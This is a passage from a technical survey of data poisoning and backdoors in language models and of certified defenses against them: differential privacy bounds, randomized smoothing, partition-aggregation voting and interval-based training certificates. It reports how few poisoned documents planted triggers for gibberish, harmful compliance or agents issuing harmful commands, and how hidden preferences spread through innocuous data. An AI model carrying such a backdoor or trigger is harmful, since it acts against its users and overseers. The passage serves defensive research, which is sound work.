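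Inserting 250 poisoned documents created the backdoor at every model size, and inserting 100 did not. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training tokens and 0.00016% of the largest model's, because the largest model trained on more than 20 times as much clean text. Earlier work had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models harder to poison. Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models learn more from each example and that this offsets the dilution.

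Their other tests showed the same pattern. When they resumed training a partly trained 6.9-billion-parameter model to make it switch from English to German after a trigger, success depended on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. When they fine-tuned an eight-billion-parameter model to comply with harmful requests after a trigger, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the number of poisoned examples required.

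The 250 documents contain about 420,000 tokens, enough to fill about 410 of VaultGemma's sequences. The average poisoned document has 1,680 tokens, so it needs at least two sequences. If a behavior has a probability of 0.001 after training on clean data, two such documents are enough that the guarantee no longer limits how likely the behavior can become. To keep that probability below one half with all 410 poisoned sequences, the group rule requires a negligible δ and an ε of about 0.015 per sequence (ln 500 ÷ 410), which is less than a hundredth of VaultGemma's ε.

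A larger privacy unit would help in some cases. If all 250 documents came from one website, a guarantee of ε = 2 for each website would limit the probability to 0.007. But such a guarantee would be much harder to achieve, and the attacker could spread the documents over several websites.

The figure of 250 comes from a simple attack. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their pretraining backdoors survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant, but they found that continued training on clean data slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor. Anthropic, an AI company that took part in the study, calls the behavior low-stakes and says it is unclear whether the pattern extends to larger models or more harmful behaviors. It adds that attackers usually find it harder to get their documents into a training set than to write enough of them.

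Later experiments support some of this caution. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with up to four billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, then turned them into agents that operate a computer through typed commands. With 0.1% of the pretraining data poisoned, a backdoor meant to make the agent run a harmful command survived all the clean training that followed. In the most successful version, for 92.7% of triggered prompts, the largest model issued the harmful command at least once in 32 attempts, compared with 13.1% for a model with 600 million parameters.

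Much smaller amounts of poisoned data had little effect. With 2,500 poisoned documents and a different kind of trigger, the largest model issued the command on only 1.4% of prompts, again with 32 attempts allowed per prompt. Those documents contained about half a million tokens, slightly more than in the 250 documents that reliably produced gibberish. The rate is imprecise because it comes from a single training run, but the result suggests that the number of documents an attacker needs depends heavily on the behavior they want to produce.

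Evidence is mixed on how model size affects whether poisoning survives later training. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) tested whether planted public discussions could make models favor one answer over another. After fine-tuning, a model with 65 million parameters kept about 40% of the effect, while models with 709 million and 1.3 billion parameters kept less than 15%. Hu and colleagues found instead that larger models kept more of the backdoor through later training. The two experiments differ in the target behavior, the kind of poison and the later training, so neither trend can safely be extended to the largest current models.

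### What an empty bound leaves open

If the bound is empty, the published ε and δ do not rule out an attack, but they do not show that the attack would work either. The bound covers every algorithm that satisfies the same ε and δ, including one designed to help the attacker. DP-SGD's clipping and noise may stop attacks that the general bound allows.

Part of this extra protection is provable. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) directly calculates the effect of a group of poisoned examples on DP-SGD, much as Charles and colleagues did for the examples of one user. If *i* poisoned examples land in the same batch, they can shift the sum of gradients by at most *i* times the clipping limit. The paper also reports that a 2023 analysis by a different Liu and coauthors mistakenly failed to account for the larger shift when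 several poisoned examples share a batch.

The same approach gives a rough estimate for VaultGemma. The earlier conversion formula for Gaussian DP gave μ ≈ 0.047 for one sequence, and μ grows in proportion to group size for small groups. The formula is unreliable at VaultGemma's tiny δ, but it should be a fair approximation for behaviors with a probability of 0.001 or more. By this estimate, four poisoned sequences could raise a probability of 0.001 to at most about 0.002, whereas the basic group rule gives no limit for a group of that size. Raising the probability to one half would take around 70 sequences.

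Even by this estimate, the guarantee gives no protection against 410 poisoned sequences. The training run would use them about 1,700 times in total. If all their gradients reached the clipping limit C and pointed in the same direction, their combined push would be about 1,700 C. The noise in that direction, added up over 100,000 steps, has a standard deviation of only about 190 C. Real poisoned gradients would not align so well, and the gradients of clean text might counteract them, so experiments are needed to find out whether such an attack would succeed.

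Waheed, Duddu and Szyller (2025), in *Amulet*, tested DP-SGD against a backdoor in a three-billion-parameter language model. They fine-tuned the model to classify excerpts from movie reviews as positive or negative by training a small set of added parameters. The poisoned records contained a trigger and had the attacker's chosen label. They measured attack success as the share of test excerpts containing the trigger to which the model gave this label, averaged over five runs.

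| Poisoned records, out of 67,349 | Attack success without DP | At ε = 8 | At ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 17.4% | 2.4% | 1.3% |
| 67 | 98.9% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| 673 | over 99.9% | 54.7% | 50.2% |
| 3,367 | 100% | 97.3% | 98.6% |

DP-SGD almost completely stopped an attack that used 67 poisoned records, halved the success rate of an attack that used 673, and did almost nothing against one that used 3,367. Waheed and colleagues explain that a few dozen poisoned records are outliers, so clipping and noise suppress their influence. Thousands of them form a group whose gradients point in a shared direction and add up. With 67 poisoned records, the model's accuracy on ordinary excerpts was 94.2% at ε = 8 and 90.1% at ε = 1, compared with 95.8% for a model trained on clean data without DP.

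They write that the results follow the group-privacy bound. The results do move in the direction the bound predicts, but the bound guarantees far less protection than they observed. For a behavior with a probability of 0.001 under clean training data, the bound exceeds 1, and so guarantees nothing, from seven poisoned records at ε = 1 and from a single record at ε = 8. The protection against 67 records at ε = 8 therefore came from how clipping and noise affected this particular attack, and the stated ε did not guarantee it. An attacker who knew that the developer used DP-SGD might design poisoned records whose gradients reinforce each other more strongly.

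Waheed and colleagues also cite less favorable results for simpler models. In one study, private models were more susceptible to poisoning than ordinary ones, because the poison and the privacy noise reduced accuracy on the same records. Another study attributed the benefit of DP-SGD to clipping alone, and the useful settings all had values of ε too large to certify anything. Waheed and colleagues' own experiment fine-tuned a classifier, and the pretraining attacks described above all targeted models trained without DP, so neither shows whether DP pretraining would have stopped those attacks.

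### Randomized smoothing

The bounds so far limit the probability of a behavior, but a certificate has to prove that an answer stays the same. Randomized smoothing is a general way to derive such a proof from bounds on probability. Researchers first used it against attacks on a model's input. To classify an image, the program makes many copies with random noise, classifies each one and returns the most common label. A small change to the image barely changes the distribution of noisy copies, so each label's share of the results barely changes either. If the most common label has a large enough lead, it remains the most common after the change.

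The same reasoning applies to poisoning if the input is the whole training set and the randomness comes from training. DP-SGD already supplies that randomness. Suppose a developer could train many models on the same data and give them all the same question. The smoothed answer is the one with the highest average probability across those models. Let p_A be that probability, and p_B the probability of the runner-up. Xie and colleagues prove that the leading answer stays in front for any number of poisoned units below

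K = (1/2ε) · ln[(p_A(e^ε − 1) + δ) / (p_B(e^ε − 1) + δ)].

The factor of 2 accounts for the same attack being able to reduce the leader's probability and increase the runner-up's. If δ is negligible, K is ln(p_A/p_B)/(2ε). With p_A = 0.90 and p_B = 0.05, K is 0.72 at ε = 2, so the certificate does not cover even one poisoned unit. At ε = 0.5 it covers two, and at ε = 0.1 it covers 14.

Those last two figures assume that the leading answer stays equally far ahead as ε shrinks. But a smaller ε requires more noise, which makes the models less accurate and narrows the lead. In experiments on images and tweets, Xie and colleagues could often certify more answers with moderate privacy than with very strong privacy. They also prove a limit on how far poisoning can reduce the attacker's expected loss, a measure of how badly the attack fails. This limit does not depend on the model giving a clear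 answer, so a smaller ε always strengthened it.

Xie and colleagues' formula uses a single pair of ε and δ. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* uses the whole curve of valid pairs, called the privacy profile. For each pair, it calculates how far poisoning could lower the leader's probability and raise the runner-up's. It keeps the strictest limit on each probability and certifies the answer if the leader's lowest possible probability is still above the runner-up's highest. R changes to the training set require R + 1 checks, one for each mix of additions and removals. For DP-SGD, the paper proves that no certificate can do better if it uses only the privacy analysis and the two answers' probabilities.

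If VaultGemma's training procedure gave one answer with probability 0.90 and the runner-up with probability 0.05, the rough Gaussian estimate would certify the first answer against about 30 poisoned sequences, but the formula with the published ε and δ would certify it against none. Nobody knows the actual probabilities, and measuring them would require repeating the training run many times. The certificate would apply to the most probable answer across those runs, but Google released the model from one run, which might give a different answer.

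Backdoors are harder to certify against because the attacker changes both the training data and the input. A certificate for one prompt does not cover the same prompt with a trigger added, and a defender who does not know the trigger cannot certify that second prompt. The privacy-profile method handles small changes to images by adding noise to both the training process and the test image, then combining the two privacy profiles. In tests on MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs), it certified more correct answers under DP-SGD than earlier accounting methods did. Inserting a trigger phrase into text is not a small change in this sense, so the method does not cover it.

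In *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, Rose and Oprea (2026) randomize the training data instead of the gradients. They train each model on a random sample of the examples, and can also add noise to the images and randomly change some labels. An f-divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ, using the ratio between them. Their method finds the largest divergence an attacker could cause, then checks whether any set of answer probabilities within that distance would rank the runner-up first.

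There are far too many possible random samples to consider each one directly. Rose and Oprea group the samples by how many poisoned examples they contain, since samples with the same number are equally dangerous in the worst case. For a sample of k examples drawn with replacement, this leaves k + 1 groups. Limits on the attacker can cover how many examples change, how much each image changes, whether labels change and how much the test image changes.

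On a version of MNIST containing only ones and sevens, a method combining sampling with noise certified over 45% of test images as correctly classified and safe from a backdoor attack that altered 2% of the training examples. An earlier method, which adds noise to every training image without sampling, gave no useful certificates when more than 0.5% of the examples were altered. The advantage depends on the attacker making small changes. In a test without triggers on the full MNIST dataset, doubling the permitted change to each poisoned image left the certificates almost no better than those from sampling alone. An attacker who writes a web page controls every word of it, so a limit on the size of each change does not suit language-model pretraining.

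Rose and Oprea trained 10,000 models for each MNIST ensemble and 1,000 for each CIFAR-10 ensemble. Training that many models is feasible for small image classifiers but not for a model like VaultGemma. Voting methods that split the data among separately trained models need fewer models and use no privacy noise.

### Behavior spread over many harmless examples

All these bounds weaken as the number of poisoned units grows, so they protect least against a behavior that comes from thousands of examples that each have a tiny effect. In subliminal learning, a model acquires a trait from data whose visible content is unrelated to it. Narang, Tajdini and colleagues (2026), in *Defense via Consensus*, reproduced an experiment of this kind by Cloud and colleagues. They gave a language model a hidden preference for pandas or eagles, had it write sequences of numbers, and removed any output that mentioned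 the animal. Copies of the original model picked up the preference when fine-tuned on the numbers.

A filter would find nothing in any single sequence of such a dataset, and removing any one sequence makes almost no difference. Suppose 10,000 sequences together raise the probability that a model names the panda as its favorite animal from 0.05 to 0.60. On average, each adds about 0.00006. Even a guarantee of ε = 0.00025 per sequence would allow this, because over 10,000 sequences it lets the probability grow by a factor of e^2.5, or about 12. The developer could truthfully claim that no single training example dominates the model's behavior, even though the dataset as a whole gave it a preference that nobody intended.

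Adding more noise would be a poor defense against poisoning spread across many examples, because DP-SGD is designed to preserve patterns that many examples share. It cannot distinguish an unwanted preference from grammar or arithmetic if both appear throughout the data. The guarantee would be relevant if the privacy unit were everything that one supplier contributed, but a developer who buys data from five suppliers would have only five units, far too few for useful training with DP.

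Narang and colleagues propose comparing data suppliers instead. They fine-tune a separate model on each supplier's data for the same task, then combine the models' predictions, keeping only the changes the models share. They use the combined predictions to write new training responses and train a fresh model on those. If one of two models makes a word 40% more likely and the other leaves it unchanged, averaging them would keep a 20% increase. Under one of Narang and colleagues' rules, the word returns to its original score because only one model changed it.

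In their experiments, this method reduced the hidden animal preferences and suppressed unsafe medical advice, while keeping the skills the datasets were meant to teach. They do not prove that it always will. The method assumes that the developer knows which supplier each example came from, and that more suppliers teach the intended skill than share any one unwanted behavior. The second assumption could fail without any attacker, for instance if several suppliers generated their data with the same language model and so passed on the same hidden preference.

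## Certified predictions from voting among separately trained models

A developer can also limit an example's influence by controlling which models train on it. If 20 models each train on a different twentieth of the data, a corrupted example reaches only one of them, and the other 19 behave exactly as they would have without it. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, used this to prove that a certain number of corrupted examples cannot change the result of a majority vote. Their certificate has no chance of error, unlike many based on randomized smoothing.

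### Deep Partition Aggregation

The method has three steps:

1. Compute a hash of each training example, which is a number that depends only on the example's own content, and use it to assign the example to one part of the data.
2. Train one model on each part, with all random choices fixed in advance.
3. Give every model the same input and return the answer that most of them choose.

Suppose answer A leads the runner-up, B, by L votes. Inserting or removing one training example changes the contents of one part, so it changes at most one model and one vote. In the worst case that model switches from A to B, which shrinks the lead by two. After k changes the lead is at least L − 2k, so if L is at least 2k + 1, A still beats B and every answer that started further behind. The proof holds whatever the attacker wrote, even if one bad example gives the attacker complete control of a model.

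For example, suppose 14 of 20 models choose A, four choose B and two choose other answers. The lead is 10, so the largest k that satisfies 2k + 1 ≤ 10 is 4. Four switches from A to B would leave A ahead by 10 to 8, and a fifth would produce a tie at 9. Levine and Feizi fix a tie-breaking rule in advance, and if it favors A, the certificate covers five changes.

As with differential privacy, rewriting an existing example can count as two changes, here because the new version may have a different hash and land in a different part. A certified radius of four therefore covers four insertions but only two rewritten examples. Exact copies all have the same hash, so a document that an attacker posts a thousand times corrupts only one model. A developer could hash the name of the source instead of the content, and the radius would then be a number of corrupted websites or suppliers. This would address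 an objection from Narang and colleagues, who point out that a limit on corrupted examples does not describe a supplier who corrupts everything it provides.

The proof fails if any model depends on examples outside its own part of the training set. Levine and Feizi noticed that the existing code they used for image training rescaled every image using statistics from the whole training set, so one example could have affected every model. They computed the statistics separately for each part instead. For text, a filter that removes near-duplicates would cause the same problem if it compared documents across parts.

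In practice, a developer has only the dataset that an attacker may already have poisoned. The certificate still works because it applies in both directions. If the lead is at least 2k + 1 and the attacker made at most k changes, the clean dataset would have produced the same answer. The developer can calculate the radius from the votes each time the models answer, so it also covers a prompt that contains an unknown trigger. But the developer cannot tell from the votes how many examples the attacker corrupted or whether the answer is right. If the 14 models are wrong, the certificate guarantees only that the clean dataset would have produced the same wrong answer.

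### Accuracy and the number of models

Even a unanimous vote can withstand changes to at most half of the models. A larger radius therefore requires more models, which leaves less data for each. The table shows Levine and Feizi's results for MNIST digits and CIFAR-10 photographs. The last column gives the number of changes at which half of the test images still have a correct and certified answer.

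| Dataset | Models | Average accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Changes that half of the images survive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 23.2% | 44.5% | none |

Digits are easy enough to classify that the vote among 3,000 models is still usually correct when each is trained on only about 20 images. On photographs, increasing the number of models from 50 to 250 lowers accuracy and the typical certified radius, because the weaker models agree less often.

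The loss of accuracy is larger on harder tasks. Wang and Feizi (2023), in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, trained models on 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 categories. A single model chose the right category 52.5% of the time, a vote of three models 35.9%, and a vote of 16 models 18.3%. Training all 16 models took 2.9 hours, compared with 5.3 hours for the single large one, because each of the 16 networks was narrower. Classifying the 50,000 test photographs with the 16 models took about eight times as long, at 119 seconds instead of 15.

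Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022) conjecture in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* that if the best possible learner needs n clean examples to answer a question accurately, no defense can tolerate more than roughly N/n corrupted examples in a training set of N. The intuition is that with N/n corrupted examples, a random sample of n contains one on average. They prove the conjecture for several idealized tasks, but not in general.

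One of those tasks is pure memorization, where the label of one item reveals nothing about any other. A defense on this task can tolerate only about as many corruptions as the dataset has copies of the item. Items with few copies are the rare facts in Feldman's long tail, which differential privacy also makes hard to learn. In a vote among 20 models, only one model trains on a fact that appears in a single document, and the other 19 can outvote it. Every kind of certificate has this limit, because an answer that would change if three documents were removed cannot be certified against three removals.

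If the conjecture is true, voting is within a constant factor of the best possible defense, and the way to improve it is to find learners that need less data. Wang and colleagues doubled the certified robustness of voting on CIFAR-10 and tripled it on a collection of German traffic signs, without losing accuracy, just by changing how they varied the training images.

Levine and Feizi got much better results in a setting where the attacker can change only the labels. Each model can then safely learn general features from all the images, while taking labels only from its own part of the data. With 1,000 models on CIFAR-10, this version kept 89.0% accuracy, and the predictions for half of the images were certified to withstand 392 changed labels. Fine-tuning a pretrained language model works in much the same way, since the model has already learned most of what it needs and can learn a task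 from few examples.

### Finite aggregation and run-off elections

The basic certificate assumes that every corrupted example takes a vote from the leader and gives it to the runner-up. Two later methods show that attackers often cannot do this much damage.

Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation*, give each example to several models. For instance, they might split the data into 40 pieces and train 40 models on two pieces each, with every piece going to two models. Each model still trains on a twentieth of the data, and one corrupted example can change two votes out of 40, the same share as one out of 20. But the developer knows which two models share each piece. If one of them already votes for the runner-up, corrupting that model doesn't help the attacker, so the example can shrink the lead by only two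 votes instead of four. For k corrupted examples, the certificate adds up the damage from the k most harmful pieces.

Even with 32 times as many models, finite aggregation increased the share of test images with a correct and certified answer by at most 3.1 percentage points on MNIST, 3.9 on CIFAR-10 and 4.8 on the traffic signs.

*Run-Off Election* (Rezaei, Banihashem and colleagues, 2023) changes how the votes are counted. The first round finds the two most popular answers. In the second, every model votes for whichever of the two it scores higher, so models whose first choice was eliminated still affect the result.

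Suppose nine of 20 models label a picture "cat", six "dog" and five "bird". "Cat" leads by three, so the certificate for a simple vote covers one change. If all the "bird" models score "cat" above "dog", and all the "dog" models score "cat" above "bird", then "cat" would win a run-off against "dog" by 14 to 6 and against "bird" by 15 to 5. Overturning either result would take at least four changes. But an attacker could eliminate "cat" in the first round with three changes, by moving one of its votes to "dog" and two to "bird", which leaves "cat" with six votes and the others with seven each. The attack that needs the fewest changes limits the certificate, so the run-off certificate covers two changes, one more than the simple vote.

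Run-offs need no additional training. In one set of CIFAR-10 experiments, Rezaei and colleagues took about three hours to train the models for a run-off and 47.3 hours for finite aggregation. Against larger attacks, run-offs sometimes certified more images than finite aggregation, even when finite aggregation used 32 times as much training. Run-offs slightly reduced accuracy on clean data because they also count models that are poor at judging the image.

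Improving the voters can help more than improving how their votes are counted. Rezaei and colleagues trained 32 models on each of 50 parts of CIFAR-10, averaged the scores within each part and held a run-off. This method certified correct answers against 20 changes to the training data for 47.6% of test images, compared with 19.9% for finite aggregation with the same number of models.

### Stability and validity of generated text

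An image classifier chooses one label, but a language model writes a sequence of tokens, each of which depends on the ones before it. A certificate for one token therefore holds only if the earlier tokens stay the same. Suppose the vote on the tenth token of an answer has a certified radius of four. If an attacker can change the first token with two corrupted training examples, the tenth vote will follow different text, and its certificate will no longer apply.

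With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a language model has 50,000¹⁰⁰ possible answers of 100 tokens. Many of them mean the same thing, so a guarantee that no word can change is often stricter than necessary. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) therefore defines two guarantees. An answer is stable against k changes to the training data if none of its tokens can change. It is valid if no k changes can make the model produce a specified harmful output.

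Stability matters in a laboratory procedure, where using 2.2 grams instead of 2.3 could ruin the result. In cleaning advice, it hardly matters whether the answer begins with "You should" or "To clean", but the model must not recommend mixing bleach with ammonia.

To certify stability, the models vote on one token at a time, adding each winner to the text before the next vote. The radius for the whole passage is the smallest radius of any of its tokens. If the attacker's k changes are within that radius, the first token stays the same, so every model receives the same text before the second vote. The second token then stays the same too, and so on. The same corrupted models can affect every vote, but each vote's certificate already allows for all k of them.

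Ghitu and Wicker certify validity with an algorithm called Targeted Partition Aggregation. It calculates the cheapest way to make one particular answer win:

1. Take votes from the leading answer and give them to the target until the leader is level with the second answer.
2. Take votes from both of these until they are level with the third, and continue in the same way.
3. Stop when the target has as many votes as any other answer. The number of votes moved is the smallest number of changes that could produce a tie, and any smaller number is safe.

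Suppose the models cast 8 votes for A, 7 for B and 5 for C. A's win can't be certified, because switching one vote from A to B would make B win. But suppose a harmful answer, D, has no votes. To tie D with the other answers, an attacker would have to switch five votes to it, three from A and two from B, leaving all four answers with 5 votes each. The vote therefore provably won't produce D after any four changes, even though a single change could alter which answer wins.

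If the target is the runner-up, the calculation should agree with the ordinary certificate. In the vote of 14 to 4, five changes produce a tie, so the radius is four. The paper's printed formula appears to add the target's starting votes, which would give nine changes instead of five. It needs to subtract those four votes, or the certificate overstates the guarantee. The error doesn't affect targets that start with no votes.

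For a harmful sentence, Ghitu and Wicker give the models the prompt and the beginning of the sentence, and calculate how many changes it would take to force the next token. They repeat this for each token and report the smallest number. This is stricter than necessary for blocking the exact sentence, since an attacker has to change the vote on every token. But it covers only the wording that the developer specified, so a proof that the models will not write "mix bleach with ammonia" does not rule out the same advice in other words.

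Voting on every token is slow, because all the models have to finish each token before any can start the next. Instead, each model can write a short phrase on its own, and the models then vote on whole phrases. Checking a harmful sentence takes about a fifth of the computation when phrases are five tokens long. With longer phrases, the votes split among slightly different wordings, so the winner's lead shrinks. In Ghitu and Wicker's tests, phrases later in an answer had larger radii than earlier ones, largely because the models tended to give the same stock refusal, so a large radius can simply reflect an answer with little content.

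### Tool calls from 500 models

Ghitu and Wicker's largest test concerns agents that call external tools, such as a program that transfers money. They divided 50,000 training examples covering 150 tools into 500 parts of 100 and fine-tuned a separate copy of a language model with about one billion parameters on each part. They counted an answer as correct if it called the right tool.

| Version | Accuracy | Median certified radius | Time per answer on one graphics chip |
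|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning, one model | 40% | not applicable | 0.3 seconds |
| 500 models, all layers adapted | 67% | 249 | 150 seconds |
| 500 models, last three layers adapted | 54% | 163 | up to 5.9 times faster than with all layers adapted |

A radius of 249 is the highest possible with 500 models unless the tie-breaking rule favors the original answer, so the vote was unanimous or nearly so in at least half of the test cases. An attacker would have to corrupt about 0.5% of the training data to change such an answer. The test treated every other valid tool call as harmful, so validity was almost the same as stability.

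The accuracy figures show that 100 examples per model are enough to learn something useful. Ghitu and Wicker do not report the accuracy of a single model fine-tuned on all 50,000 examples, so readers cannot tell how much splitting the data reduced accuracy. About a third of the voted answers were wrong, and a wrong answer can also have a large radius.

The 150-second latency comes from running the 500 models one after another. Ghitu and Wicker note that running them in parallel would bring it back to 0.3 seconds, but each answer would still take 500 times the computation of a single model.

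Narang and colleagues avoid this in their consensus method by training one new model on the combined output of several. In their tests, the new model closely matched both the wanted and unwanted behavior of the group. A model trained this way on the output of a certified vote would keep the guarantee only if the prompts came from a trusted source and every voted response was certified as stable against k changes. Those changes could then not affect the new model's training data, so the new model would also be the same.

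### Preference training with 20 models

In preference training, a model learns from pairs of responses in which people have marked the better one. Developers use it to teach models to refuse dangerous requests. Ghitu and Wicker divided a dataset of such pairs published by Anthropic into 20 parts and trained 20 copies of each of three language models. For validity, the harmful target was a response from the dataset that was helpful but potentially unsafe.

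The table shows the percentage of prompts for which the first token of the answer could be certified. The first token matters because it often determines whether a model refuses ("Sorry") or complies ("Sure").

| Model and guarantee | 1 change | 3 changes | 5 changes | 7 changes | 9 changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo (1 billion parameters), stable, simple vote | 94.6 | 83.2 | 70.2 | 58.5 | 45.5 |
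| OLMo, stable, run-off | 100 | 99.6 | 96.3 | 85.5 | 62.0 |
| OLMo, valid | 100 | 100 | 99.1 | 82.6 | 54.8 |
| Gemma 2 (2 billion), stable, simple vote | 86.3 | 66.2 | 45.2 | 26.8 | 9.6 |
| Gemma 2, stable, run-off | 100 | 98.9 | 90.6 | 72.5 | 42.4 |
| Gemma 2, valid | 100 | 100 | 98.5 | 65.6 | 26.2 |
| Qwen 1.5 (4 billion), stable, simple vote | 91.8 | 79.7 | 67.4 | 50.2 | 22.5 |
| Qwen 1.5, stable, run-off | 100 | 99.2 | 94.8 | 80.1 | 53.9 |
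| Qwen 1.5, valid | 100 | 99.0 | 95.6 | 72.6 | 38.6 |

A prediction made by simple vote survives nine changes only if all 20 models agree, or 19 of them if ties go to the leader. Run-offs help far more here than they did with images, probably because language models spread their votes over many possible first words.

Stability can be certified only near the start of an answer. With run-offs, the certified part averaged about eight tokens against one change and about one token against nine changes. For validity, it averaged 20 to 25 tokens against one change and eight to nine tokens against nine changes.

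Ghitu and Wicker also calculate how many of 100 prompts an attacker could affect at once. An attacker who needs to corrupt different models for different prompts must divide the allowed changes among those models. They report first-token validity of at least 92% for all three models with this method, even against nine changes. But the optimization problem printed in the paper lets the attacker exploit only models that already vote for the harmful token, which is the opposite of what the proof describes. The figures in the table do not depend on the printed problem, so they are safer to rely on.

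They then tested the 20-model vote against a real attack, altering 10% of the preference data so that a trigger phrase would make the models mention a chosen subject, such as Tesla or immigration. They measured the attack's success by how much more often the subject came up after the trigger than it did with a model trained on clean data. Voting reduced success in all 24 comparisons. For the attack that worked best on a single model, success fell from 48.9% to 5.7%, and for another it fell from 40.5% to 2.9%.

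The certificates do not explain these results, because they cover at most about ten changes and the attack reached every part of the data. Some of the improvement may also come from shorter training rather than voting. To keep the total computation equal, Ghitu and Wicker trained the single model for 5,000 steps and each of the 20 voters for only 250, so each voter had far less opportunity to learn the backdoor. Testing one voter alone would have separated the effect of shorter training from that of voting.

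### Shared base models and pretraining

Ghitu and Wicker's certificates cover only the fine-tuning data. Their 500 tool-calling models started as copies of the same pretrained model. If an attacker had planted a backdoor during pretraining, all 500 could have inherited it and voted unanimously for the attacker's answer. The certificate would then show the maximum radius and still be correct, because no small change to the fine-tuning data would alter the result.

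To cover pretraining as well, a developer would have to pretrain every voter separately. Souly and colleagues created backdoors with 250 poisoned documents. Certifying a prediction against 250 changes requires a lead of 501 votes, and therefore at least 501 models, even if they always agree. Souly and colleagues trained their largest model on 260 billion tokens. Splitting that corpus into 501 parts would give each model about 519 million tokens, less than a tenth of what their smallest model trained on. By the usual rule of 20 tokens per parameter, each voter would have about 26 million parameters.

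The models are also unlikely to be unanimous. If 80% of them chose one answer and 10% chose the runner-up, the developer would need 716 models, each trained on about 363 million tokens.

This approach is less impractical with a larger corpus. VaultGemma's 13 trillion tokens would give each of 501 models about 26 billion, enough to train 1.3 billion parameters by the same rule. Training them all would take about 10²³ operations, roughly a third of what VaultGemma's private training run used. However, generating each token would require running all 501 models, which together would have about 650 billion parameters. Separately pretrained models would probably also agree less often than copies of one model do, so many of their answers would have a radius much smaller than 250.

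A vote may resist attacks well beyond its certified radius. Wang and Feizi tested a vote of 16 models on photographs. Such a vote can certify a prediction against at most about eight changes to the training data, but it cut the success rate of a backdoor attack with 32 poisoned images from 70% to 23%. With 384 poisoned images, the attack still succeeded about 97% of the time.

Souly and colleagues' results suggest that a similar effect could protect pretraining. If a developer divided the 260-billion-token corpus among 20 models, each would train on 13 billion tokens and only 12 or 13 of the 250 poisoned documents. In models trained on about that many tokens, even 100 poisoned documents failed to create the backdoor. An attacker who knew the hash function could put all 250 documents in one model's share of the data, but would gain only one vote. Winning 11 of the 20 votes would take 2,750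 documents, at 250 per model. This is an extrapolation, and the protection would be weaker against an attack that needs fewer documents per model. The certificate for those 20 models would still cover no more than about ten documents.

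## Certificates computed from the training procedure itself

Gradient training is a known sequence of calculations, so a developer can work out how far a bad example could push the model. Voting certificates instead assume that one bad example could take complete control of the model that trains on it. With the calculated approach, the developer trains and runs only one model. During training, the program tracks the lowest and highest values that each parameter could have if an attacker had changed up to k training examples. The final intervals enclose every model that the attacker could have produced. If all of those models give the same answer to an input, the answer has a certificate for k changes.

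### An interval around one parameter

Suppose a model has one parameter, θ, and predicts that every delivery takes θ days. The training data are four deliveries that took 1, 2, 2 and 3 days. The model's error on a delivery of y days is half the square of θ − y, so the gradient is θ − y. Each training step uses all four examples and subtracts half of their average gradient from θ. If θ starts at 0, the gradients are −1, −2, −2 and −3, which average −2, so the first step moves θ to 1.

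Suppose an attacker can replace one of the four examples with any number (k = 1). An extreme number could produce a huge gradient, so the program clips every gradient to between −4 and 4. To make θ as large as possible, the attacker replaces the 1 with a huge number. The gradients become −2, −2, −3 and −4, and θ moves to 1.375. To make θ as small as possible, the attacker replaces the 3 with a huge negative number, and θ moves to only 0.125. Every other attack leaves θ between these two values.

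The program starts the second step with only a lower bound of 0.125 and an upper bound of 1.375 on θ. It calculates the range of each gradient over that interval, allows for one replaced example, and finds that the average gradient lies between −2.66 and 0.78. It then subtracts half the highest average gradient from the lowest θ, and half the lowest average gradient from the highest θ. The new interval for θ runs from −0.27 to 2.70.

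| Step | θ without an attack | Values that attacks can reach | Calculated interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.13 to 1.38 | 0.13 to 1.38 |
| 2 | 1.50 | 0.20 to 2.23 | −0.27 to 2.70 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 0.25 to 2.77 | −1.15 to 4.18 |
| 4 | 1.88 | 0.28 to 3.11 | −2.60 to 5.97 |

From the second step on, the interval is too wide because it combines values that cannot occur together. A high θ has high gradients, which pull it back toward the data. The calculation treats θ and its gradient as independent, so it pairs the lowest θ with the gradients of the highest θ. *MIBP-Cert* (Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz, 2024) points out that intervals updated this way can only grow, even when training converges.

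Suppose the company warns customers whenever the model predicts three days or more. After two steps, the interval proves that no attack can trigger a warning. After three steps, the interval no longer proves this, even though attacks can raise θ only to 2.77. After four steps, an attack can trigger the warning, so no valid certificate exists.

### Abstract Gradient Training

Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues (2025), in *Abstract Gradient Training*, extend this calculation to neural networks. At each training step, their program does the following:

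1. It runs each example through the network with an interval in place of every parameter, which gives an interval for every neuron's output.
2. It works backward from the error to get an interval for each entry of the example's gradient.
3. It combines the examples' gradients, allowing for the k changes that would do the most damage.
4. It updates each parameter's interval as in the delivery example.

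To certify a prediction, the program runs the input through the finished network, again with intervals. The prediction is safe if the chosen answer's lowest possible score is above the highest possible score of every other answer.

Abstract Gradient Training covers two types of attacker. A bounded attacker can alter up to k examples, but can change each input value and label only by a set amount. This restriction limits the gradients, so the developer can leave the training algorithm unchanged. An unbounded attacker can replace up to k examples with anything, so the developer has to clip the gradients. Unlike DP-SGD, the method clips each entry of the gradient separately. The k new examples can then shift each entry of the summed gradient by at most k times the clipping limit.

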